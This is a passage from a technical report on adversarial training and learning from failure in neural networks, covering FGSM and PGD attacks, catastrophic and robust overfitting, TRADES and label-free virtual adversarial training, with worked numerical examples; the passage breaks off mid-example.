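# Adversarial training and learning from failure in unsupervised neural networks

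## What adversarial training and learning from failure mean

Adversarial training is a family of methods in which one procedure searches for inputs that a neural network handles badly and another adjusts the network in response. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers, which learn from pictures that people have labelled. Much of machine learning now starts from unlabelled data, where the methods need some rethinking because it is hard to recognise a wrong answer without a right one to compare it with. "Learning from failure" is a looser phrase that covers adversarial training and two other practices that have little to do with attacks.

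### Networks, losses and encoders

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in a list of numbers and returns another. For example, it can take in the pixel values of a photograph and return a score for each kind of object it can recognize. Training uses a loss, a number that is lower when the output is better. The gradient of the loss measures how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Each training step computes this gradient on a batch of examples and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss.

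With labelled data, the loss compares the network's output with the label "car". Unsupervised training uses no human labels. It includes self-supervised training, in which the targets come from the data itself. For example, a program might hide part of the photograph and use the missing pixels as the target. It might instead make two different crops of the photograph and use a contrastive loss, which pulls the outputs for the two crops together and pushes the outputs for other photographs away. The usual product is an encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other programs can use.

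In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used a network with about a billion parameters that had learned, without labels, from roughly 10 million YouTube images. They left the network unchanged and trained a classifier on the output of its last layer to detect whether an image showed a car. Then they altered photographs of cars that the classifier had labelled correctly. The altered photographs look almost identical to the originals to a person, but the classifier no longer labelled them as cars.

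### Adversarial examples, threat models and budgets

Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a network fail, and an attack is a procedure that searches for one. Many attacks use the same calculation as training but hold the parameters fixed. They compute how the loss responds to each pixel of the car photograph, then change the pixels to increase the loss.

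In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use a linear unit to show how a change too small to see can have a large effect. A linear unit multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker raises each value by ε if its weight is positive and lowers it by ε if its weight is negative. If the weights have an average absolute value of *m*, the total shifts by ε·*m*·*n*, which grows with the number of inputs even though none of them moves by more than ε. With 150,000 pixel values, an *m* of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the total shifts by 10.5. They hypothesize that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them.

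Learning without labels does not protect a network from adversarial attack. Szegedy and colleagues also attacked a classifier for handwritten digits built on an autoencoder, a network that learns by reproducing its own input. An average distortion of 0.086 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to zero. Distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 did the same to two networks that had learned from labels. Slightly larger random noise, 0.1, made the autoencoder-based classifier misread only 0.8% of the digits, so the damage depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size.

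A claim that a network resists attack means little without a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) calls this an attack model and defines it as a set of allowed changes to each input. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge. White-box attacks use the network's parameters and gradients, while black-box attacks rely on submitting inputs and observing outputs. The OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a catalogue entry on a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, similarly lists the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

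The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, it is usually a limit on the change to each pixel value. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by up to eight steps. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy reason that a classifier should not react to differences below 1/255, because such a file already discards them. But a budget is hard to interpret without knowing the data. They set ε at 0.25 for handwritten digits, because those images are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them after a change of that size.

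Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network handles correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still handles correctly under a stated attack, so it depends on which attack is used. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They reported a robust accuracy of 46% against their strongest attacks and more than 64% against weaker attacks made without access to the network.

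### Two kinds of adversarial training

Zhao and colleagues use "adversarial training" to mean including adversarial examples in the training process to make a network robust. A developer alters the car photographs to fool the network, trains it to handle the altered versions correctly, then repeats the process with the updated network. Mathematically, the training minimises the worst loss that any allowed change can produce.

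The other kind produces a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* in 2014. A GAN has two networks: a generator, which turns random numbers into samples such as pictures of cars, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those samples from real photographs. Each trains against the other. At the end the developer normally keeps the generator, and it doesn't matter whether the discriminator could withstand an attack on its inputs.

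People were already confusing GANs with adversarial examples in 2014, and the GAN paper includes a paragraph to separate them. An adversarial example comes from optimising an input to a classifier directly, which does not train a model to generate data. But Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial examples as a sign that GAN training could be inefficient. If an image can make a classifier confident about a class without containing anything a person would associate with that class, a generator might also get samples past the discriminator without making them realistic.

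Both kinds of adversarial training alternate between searching for failures and updating the network. In training for robustness, the search usually works on one picture at a time and produces only an altered picture. In a GAN, the generator's parameters carry the results of the search from one round to the next. In both cases, the failures change as training continues, and an update that fixes a current failure can bring back an old one. This is one way catastrophic forgetting happens, in which a network loses an earlier ability when it trains on something new.

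### Three kinds of learning from failure

Training on failures found by an attack is the kind of learning from failure closest to this report's title. Szegedy and colleagues likened it to hard-negative mining, an older practice in computer vision in which developers pick out training examples that a model handles badly and emphasise them in the next round. An attack creates new hard examples rather than selecting them from existing data. A control experiment by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed that the benefit comes from searching for failures. Their network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of attacked images before adversarial training and 17.9% after it. Training with two versions of random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% and 90.4%, because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out.

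A developer can also learn from failure without altering any input, by giving more weight to the examples that a model gets wrong. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, start from a dataset in which boats are the only objects photographed on water. A network can do well on such data by detecting water. Their remedy trains two networks at once. The loss for one of them exaggerates whatever is easy to learn, so that it comes to depend on the water. The other learns from the same examples with the weight

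W = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂),

where L₁ is the loss of the deliberately biased network on the example and L₂ is the loss of the network they want to keep. A boat on a trailer, which the biased network gets badly wrong, receives a weight close to 1. On coloured digits where the colour gave away the answer in 99.5% of the training images, this raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 35% to 63%. The method still uses class labels. What it spares the developer is labelling the misleading feature.

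The remaining kind comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (an agent) learns by trial and reward, and the failures are its own unsuccessful attempts. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have succeeded if the net had been further to the right. Their method stores the attempt a second time with the goal changed to the place the puck reached, so that the agent can learn from it as a success. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) describes this as allowing an agent to "learn from failure".

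Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, applies the idea to agents built on language models. If an agent compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the price cap, it has failed the request, but its comparison is sound and would satisfy a differently worded request. Some developers train on failed runs without rewording the request. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 2,500 failed runs outperformed one trained on 8,100 successful runs by a different teacher model. An 8-billion-parameter model improved little when trained on the same failed runs.

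In adversarial training, the developer wants the network to stop doing what it did under attack, whereas in learning from failure, the developer may want to keep much of the behaviour from a failed attempt and change only the goal attached to it.

### Early history

Networks were trained against each other without labels before the term GAN existed. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, reviews a line of work that began with "artificial curiosity" in 1990. A controller network chose actions, and a world model network predicted their consequences. The controller's reward was the prediction error that the world model was trained to minimise. Predictability minimization followed in 1991, using an encoder that turns an image into a list of code values and a predictor that estimates each value from the others. The encoder is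 trained to make those estimates wrong. Ideally, the values become statistically independent, so that none repeats information carried by the others.

Schmidhuber disputes the GAN paper's account of how close predictability minimization comes to a GAN. The GAN paper names it as the most relevant earlier work, but describes it as an aid to some other training task rather than a game in which one network maximises what the other minimises. Schmidhuber answers that there was no other task, and quotes a 1996 paper in which the encoder's units maximise "essentially the same objective function the predictors try to minimize". The quotation supports him on that narrow point. His larger argument is that a GAN is artificial curiosity with a controller that receives no input and an environment that returns a single bit, real or not. The structure does match, but how much credit the 1990 work deserves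 for this can't be settled mathematically.

Work on robustness had separate beginnings. In 2004, spammers were getting past learned filters by adding innocuous words, and by 2013 Battista Biggio and others had used gradients to attack several kinds of classifier. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing the nearly invisible changes that defeat deep networks. They also mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the training data, continually replacing part of the pool with new ones. A small digit classifier trained this way reached a test error below 1.2% on unaltered digits, compared with 1.6% using ordinary weight decay alone. Their attack was too slow for larger experiments.

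The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in December 2014, removed much of the computation needed to generate adversarial examples. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which is fast enough for a developer to generate new examples at every training step. In June 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained networks against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the permitted region after each. Their best digit classifier stayed above 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

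### Deciding what counts as failure

A network trained without labels still needs a definition of failure, which determines what failures the search can find and the update can correct. Even labelled training involves a guess. The training procedure gives an attacked photograph of a car the original's label without anyone checking it, assuming that a small change has not turned the car into something else.

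In the YouTube example, the encoder had learned without labels, but the test for failure used a car classifier that had learned with them. Without the classifier, an attack could instead target the embedding, and succeed if it moves the altered photograph's embedding far from the original's. This relies on the same assumption about small changes, and no one has to name the object. But the distance is only a stand-in for failure, because an embedding can move far without affecting whether a later classifier detects a car, while a small move in one particular direction can change the result.

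Other methods use different sources of feedback. A GAN's discriminator learns to classify pictures as "real" or "fake" through ordinary supervised training, as *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains, and the program can label the pictures automatically because the source of each one is known. Andrychowicz and colleagues use a goal test, a function that returns 1 if the puck is close enough to the target and 0 otherwise. No such function exists for requests in ordinary language, so Ding uses two language models to judge whether a reworded request fits what the agent did. On a benchmark of web tasks, human raters found 97.1% of the resulting pairs correct, so about 3% teach the agent to match a request with the wrong actions.

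A poor definition can make training fail even when every other part works. Artificial curiosity rewarded the controller wherever the world model's predictions were wrong. Schmidhuber describes how this can leave an agent stuck in front of a television showing white noise, which no model can learn to predict. The 1991 remedy was to reward the controller for improvements in the world model's predictions instead of for errors in them. The controller then gets no reward for watching white noise, because the predictions never improve.

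## The basic loop: find an input that fails, then train on it

Researchers developed the standard loop for adversarial training on labelled images. Label-free methods keep the loop and change the way it measures failure.

### The objective

Mądry and colleagues write the goal of adversarial training, to minimise the worst loss that an allowed change can produce, as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

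Here θ is the set of the network's weights (also called its parameters), x is an image, y is its label, and δ is the change to the image. S is the set of allowed changes, L is the loss, and E is the average over the data. If the attacker may change each pixel value by up to ε, S contains every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε.

If the inner maximum is small enough for a given image, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it, which is a much stronger property than surviving one particular attack. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that computing the true maximum is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. Training has to use an approximate search for every image. This search can only underestimate the worst loss, so a network may look robust because the search is poor.

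### The search for a failure

The fast gradient sign method searches in one step, using only the sign of each entry of the gradient:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

This finds the true maximum if the loss is linear within the permitted region, because a direction that raises the loss at the original image then raises it throughout the region. But a deep network's loss is curved, so the same direction may lower it further from the image.

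Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ L(θ, x′, y)) )

In this formula x′ is the current altered image and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has gone over budget back to the nearest allowed value. The attack usually starts from a random point in the permitted region. (Despite the word "descent", it climbs the loss.)

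A search like this could easily get stuck at a poor answer, so Mądry and colleagues tested PGD by running it on individual images from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the region, but their final losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. A single run is therefore usually about as good as many. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients will do much better than PGD, although the experiment can't exclude a rare point with a far higher loss.

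### One round of training

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set out the loop as an algorithm. With a random start, the program does the following for each small batch of images:

1. It draws a starting change δ, with each entry at random between −ε and ε.
2. It computes the loss on x + δ against the label y, and the gradient of that loss with respect to δ. The weights stay fixed.
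3. It moves each entry of δ by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It clips each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε, and each pixel of x + δ to the range an image file can hold.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken the chosen number of steps.
6. It computes the loss on the final x + δ, still against the label y, and adjusts the weights to lower it.
7. It discards δ and moves on to the next batch.

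Step 6 treats the attacked image as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which image is the worst. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the true worst point is still a valid direction for lowering the worst loss. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their functions have kinks and the search finds only an approximate worst point. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily, so the update works in practice. Because of step 7, though, the loop keeps no record of earlier attacks, and later training can undo an earlier fix.

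The loop can fail completely in a small network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks gave the same answer for every image, even though they could learn to classify unaltered images accurately.

### A worked example

For example, a linear classifier with weights w = (2, −1) computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and predicts class +1 when the score is positive. The input is (0.5, 0.2), its true class is +1, and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.3.

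For an input of class +1, the margin equals the score, and a positive margin means a correct answer. Here the margin is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is 0.371.

The search starts with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is −0.310 × (2, −1) = (−0.620, 0.310), where 0.310 is 1/(1 + e^0.8). The attack moves each coordinate by 0.3 in the direction of its gradient's sign, lowering the first and raising the second. The attacked input is (0.2, 0.5). Its margin is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the classifier now gets it wrong, and the loss has risen to 0.744.

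PGD reaches the same point more slowly. Suppose it starts from the random change (0.2, −0.1) and takes steps of 0.1. The first entry moves from 0.2 to −0.3 in five steps. The second reaches 0.3 in four. The fifth step moves it to 0.4, and the projection returns it to 0.3.

**The update.** The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the attacked input, is −0.525 × (0.2, 0.5) = (−0.105, −0.262). The program multiplies this gradient by the learning rate, here 1, and subtracts the result from the weights, which become about (2.105, −0.738). The signs of the weights have not changed, so (0.2, 0.5) is still the worst input. Its margin is now 0.421 − 0.369, or about +0.05, so the classifier gets it right.

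An ordinary training step on the unaltered input would have given weights of about (2.155, −0.938). That raises the clean margin from 0.8 to 0.89, but the worst-case margin is still negative, at −0.04, because the attacker can always lower the margin by 0.3 times the sum of the absolute weights. The ordinary step increases this sum from 3 to 3.09, while the adversarial step cuts it to 2.84, mostly by moving the second weight closer to zero.

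Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy point out that the fast gradient sign method is exact for this kind of classifier. Training on the worst input amounts to minimising

log(1 + exp(ε · (|w₁| + |w₂|) − margin)),

which resembles a common penalty on the size of the weights. The difference is that this penalty sits inside the loss, so it fades once the margin is comfortable. They also show how badly an ordinary linear classifier does without such training. One that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6% got 99% of them wrong under a one-step attack with ε at 0.25.

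### Choosing the norm and the budget

The example limits each coordinate separately (an ℓ∞ limit). The main alternative, an ℓ2 limit, caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. The choice should depend on what a real attacker could do. The ℓ∞ limit makes the step size easier to choose, because every step moves each pixel by the same amount, but this is a weak reason to prefer it.

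A larger budget makes the network's task harder and eventually impossible. On a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey. Mądry and colleagues use this to discredit an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which relied on the fast gradient sign method alone.

Even the usual budget of 8/255 is sometimes too large. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues collected the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify them. The team judged 727 invalid, because the labelled object was no longer recognisable or the image now seemed to show something else. Their preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also produce such images, in which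 case the loop trains the network on wrong labels.

A budget set too small can leave a network vulnerable to larger changes. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did at least as well against smaller changes as against those used in training, but the digit classifier's accuracy fell sharply just above its training budget.

### Steps and cost

Each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the network, so training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, and 40 steps of 0.01 for digits, with a budget of 0.3. They saw no point in restarting the attack several times per batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. Ten steps has since become common, and Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that each training iteration then takes about nine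 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Testing with more attack steps still finds more failures. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on seven-step attacks was 50.0% accurate against a seven-step attack and 45.8% accurate against a 20-step one.

Two well-known methods save time. "Free" adversarial training uses a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the image and the weights, and repeats each batch several times so that the attack can build up. Wong and colleagues went back to the one-step attack and added a random start. Their method takes about twice as much computation per epoch (one pass through the training data) as ordinary training. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes, compared with more than 80 hours using the original PGD code on the same hardware.

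Most of that gain came from the faster learning-rate schedule, lower-precision arithmetic and different network that Wong and colleagues also used. With those changes, seven-step PGD and "free" training each reached the same accuracy in about 17 minutes. The one-step attack alone therefore made training about three times faster, and it brings a risk that PGD with many steps largely avoids.

### Catastrophic overfitting

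During one-step training, a reasonably robust network can lose all of its robust accuracy without warning within an epoch or two. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical case on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the fast gradient sign method jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who measured only the latter would think training was going very well.

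The collapse happens when the loss stops being close to linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point in the permitted region around it. The average cosine between the two was 0.95 before the collapse (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular) and fell to 0.05 within an epoch. A one-step attack relies on the gradient staying the same across the region, so it stopped finding damaging changes, and the network went on training with harmless ones. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust because its gradients are no longer useful to the attack.

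The same thing happened in a network with one layer of four filters (small pattern detectors that slide over the image). One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small amounts of noise. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set it to zero, the cosine rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters that caused this.

The random start helps, but its effect depends on the step size. Wong and colleagues tested one-step training at a budget of 8/255. Final accuracy under PGD was 0% without a random start and 44.0% with one. Increasing the step size to 10/255 raised accuracy to 46.1%, but at 16/255 it collapsed again. Wong and colleagues thought the random start worked by making the attacked images more varied.

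Andriushchenko and Flammarion make a good case against that explanation. They trained with ten-step PGD but forced every pixel to change by the full budget, up or down, which removes the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD. They argue that a random start followed by clipping helps by making the average change smaller, since a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. If so, a smaller step should work without randomness, and it did. With training stopped before any collapse, a fixed step of 7/255 gave 45.4% and the random start gave 45.6%.

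Their account also explains why the random start stops working at larger perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, the random start extended the usable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero again at 10/255. Two-step PGD and "free" training also collapsed, at still larger budgets.

The remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the loss:

1 − cos( gradient at x, gradient at x + η ),

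where η is a random change within the budget. This keeps the gradients aligned, so that the one-step attack stays accurate. It prevented the collapse at budgets up to 32/255, and in runs as long as 200 epochs, but training took about three times as long as with the plain one-step method. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, found that aligning the network's outputs instead of its gradients took half the time of GradAlign and worked better. They then dropped the alignment altogether and kept only random noise, which they add to the image itself rather than to the attacker's change.

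These results vary between datasets. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain one-step training did not, the reverse of what happened on CIFAR-10. They lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance. In their 2024 survey, Zhao and colleagues still list catastrophic overfitting among four major challenges for adversarial training.

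Anyone using a one-step attack should therefore monitor for the collapse, which takes little compute. Wong and colleagues run a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. Stopping preserves some robustness, but the network may be only half trained. In their run without a random start, the stopped network had 38.9% robust accuracy and 71.1% clean accuracy. The run with a random start did not collapse and reached 85.3% clean accuracy.

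### Attacked images alone, or a mixture

Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had trained on both clean and attacked images, giving equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its attacked version. This worked well enough that they did not try other weights.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, developed a mixture with a clearer rationale. They divide the failures under attack into two groups. The network already gets some inputs wrong without an attack. It gets others right, but they lie so close to the boundary between classes that an allowed change can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each group:

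min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output on the clean image, and x′ ranges over the images within the budget. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalises any difference between the outputs on the clean and the attacked image, whether or not either is correct. The program finds x′ by running PGD on the second term. It must first add a little random noise to x, because at x′ = x the two outputs are the same and the gradient is zero.

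The factor 1/λ sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy hardly changed. The second term contains no label, so it works on unlabelled images. Label-free attacks build on the same idea.

Much of TRADES's apparent lead in robustness came from when training stopped. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, using a larger network and a factor of 6, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, got 57.7% under the same attack from plain PGD training, just by keeping an earlier version of the network. When they let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy fell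 to 49.4%. The main argument for TRADES is therefore the control it gives over the balance between accuracy and robustness.

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) draw several attacked versions of each image and weight each one in proportion to exp(−c · loss), where c is a positive constant, so the most damaging versions count least. They aim to raise the probability that the network withstands a small random change to the image, and they report consistent gains on that measure. They also found that using the same weights in ordinary PGD training raised this probability. This goal is weaker than the min-max objective, because a network can withstand random noise and still fail under attack, as the autoencoder-based digit classifier did.

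### Robust overfitting and early stopping

The drop that Rice and colleagues saw in TRADES is an example of robust overfitting. After a certain point, further training keeps improving accuracy on attacked training images, while accuracy on attacked test images gradually gets worse. This happens with both strong and weak attacks.

When Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. (They report these results as errors of 43.2% and 51.4%.) On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, further training lowered a published network's robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%. This surprised people because a deep network's test performance on unaltered images tends to keep improving even after the network fits its training data perfectly.

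Robust overfitting needs a different check from catastrophic overfitting. Attacking a single batch of training images is enough to detect catastrophic overfitting, but not robust overfitting, because accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. To detect robust overfitting, a developer has to set some images aside, attack them regularly during training, and watch for the point where accuracy on them diverges from accuracy on the attacked training images. The remedies also differ. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with GradAlign for more than 30 epochs still made robustness on test images slightly worse, even though catastrophic overfitting did not occur.

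The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that did best on the attacked held-out images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the version they selected with them had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, close to the 53.3% of the best version at any point in training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had used the same idea in 2014, before the problem had a name. They decided when to stop by the error on attacked held-out images, because they noticed it was still changing after the error on clean ones had levelled off.

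Rice and colleagues tried several standard treatments for overfitting on the same kind of network. None beat early stopping when training ran to the end:

| Remedy | Robust accuracy at the end | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on absolute weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout (masking a patch of each image) | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 50.9% | 53.7% |
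| Extra images with machine-made labels | 52.9% | 59.8% |

Smoother learning-rate schedules made the curves smoother, but robust accuracy still declined and its peak was lower. Larger networks reached higher robust accuracy but also lost part of it by the end of training.

The problem may be avoidable. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that large networks can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on attacked test data, if the classes are well separated and the data and budget meet certain conditions. Some gap between training and test robustness remains regardless. Their proof constructs such networks directly, so it doesn't guarantee that the usual training loop will find one.

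### Extra and synthetic data

The remedy in the last row of the table is the exception. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labeled by a classifier trained in the ordinary way, not by people. Robust accuracy then varied so much between epochs that its average at the end of training was no better than with early stopping. But by picking a good epoch, they reached 59.8%, about 6.5 percentage points above the best result without the extra data.

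The developer first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and uses it to generate labels for the rest, called pseudo-labels. Adversarial training then runs on both sets. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) includes a formula for doing this with TRADES. For a labelled image, the network's output under attack has to match its own output on the clean image. For an unlabelled image, it has to match the ordinary classifier's output on the clean image, so the target includes any mistakes that classifier makes.

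Developers can also generate the extra images. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks on up to 300 million different synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10, most of them from diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in stages. They used seven sets of images of varying quality, with Fréchet inception distances (FID) from 35.5 to 1.65. FID is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones.

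Better images gave more robust networks for the same amount of computation, and they also changed how best to divide that computation between network size and number of images. With the worst images, the ideal network size grew as the 0.73 power of the amount of computation and the ideal number of images only as the 0.27 power, so it was better to build a larger network than to generate more poor images. With one of the best sets, the powers were 0.56 and 0.43, so network and dataset should grow at similar rates. One network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7% robust accuracy, about a percentage point above the previous record holder in the comparison. However, the generators imitate CIFAR-10, so this doesn't show that a developer could do without real images.

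Their full recipe combines most of the choices above. It uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, ten PGD steps of 2/255, the TRADES loss with a factor of 5, and batches with seven synthetic images for every real one. It also keeps a running average of the weights during training. They calculate that a developer who needs a network that takes less computation to run can halve its size from the ideal with only about 10% more computation in training, provided that the smaller network sees more images.

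## Adversarial training from scratch without labels

In the standard loop, the attack raises the loss against the label, and the update then lowers that same loss. Without labels, the attack can instead try to change the network's own prediction, make the network mistake one image for another, or push the embedding as far as possible from its original position.

Without labels, the update must also train the network to keep its outputs for different images apart, because a network that gives the same output for every image is useless even though no attack can change its prediction or embedding. The methods below differ a good deal in how they do this.

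### Changing the network's own prediction

In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) use the network's current prediction as a "virtual" label. The attack succeeds if it moves the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. A longer paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), defines the worst change to an image x as

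r = argmax over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε of D( p(x), p(x + r) )

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. Training then lowers D at this r, holding p(x) fixed so that only the output for the altered image changes.

As in TRADES, the gradient is zero at the unaltered image, so an ordinary gradient step can't begin this search. Because D is at its minimum there, it behaves close to the image like ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The worst small change therefore points in the direction in which D curves upward most steeply, which is the dominant eigenvector of H. Miyato and colleagues approximate it like this:

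1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of D at r = ξd, where ξ is tiny (10⁻⁶ in their experiments).
3. Rescale that gradient to length ε and use it as r.
4. Update the weights to lower D at r, together with the ordinary loss on the labelled images.

Apart from a scaling factor, step 2 multiplies d by H, which turns d towards H's dominant eigenvector. More rounds would turn it further, but one was enough in the experiments. Training took at most three times as much computation as usual.

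With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the method misclassified 14.9% of unaltered test images, compared with 18.6% when random changes replaced the attack. It was meant to improve accuracy when labels are few, not to resist attacks. The labelled images also prevented the collapse to a single output.

In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to robustness. Like TRADES, their method treats answers that change under attack separately from ordinary mistakes. Changed answers made up about three-quarters of the failures under attack in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, and finding them doesn't require labels.

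Their method combines two losses on the unlabelled images: the loss of Miyato and colleagues, with multi-step PGD as the attack, and the usual adversarial loss with pseudo-labels. With 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images, it reached 54.1% robust accuracy, compared with 32.5% using the labelled images alone and 55.5% using labels for all the images. Even when 48% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, training on them gave robust accuracy 6.3 percentage points higher than the purely supervised methods.

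These scores come from a fairly weak attack, a 20-step version of the fast gradient sign method. Uesato and colleagues' largest network, also trained on 200,000 pictures from web searches, was 63.7% accurate under this attack and 56.3% accurate under a stronger one. Every network was tested with the same attack, so the comparison between labelled and unlabelled data probably holds, but the scores themselves are likely too high. Increasing the number of web pictures from 200,000 to 500,000 lowered a smaller network's accuracy under the stronger attack from 53.4% to 49.0%, because many of the additional pictures looked unlike anything in CIFAR-10.

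### Moving the embedding

When an encoder has no classifier on top, an attack can maximise the squared distance that the embedding moves:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

Like the divergence, this distance is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so the attack has to start from a random change.

The choice of start can also affect the answer. Suppose an encoder multiplies a two-number input by the matrix [[3, −1], [1, 2]], and the attacker may change each number by up to 0.1. A change of (a, b) moves the embedding by (3a − b, a + 2b), so the squared distance is

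10a² − 2ab + 5b²

and its gradient is (20a − 2b, 10b − 2a).

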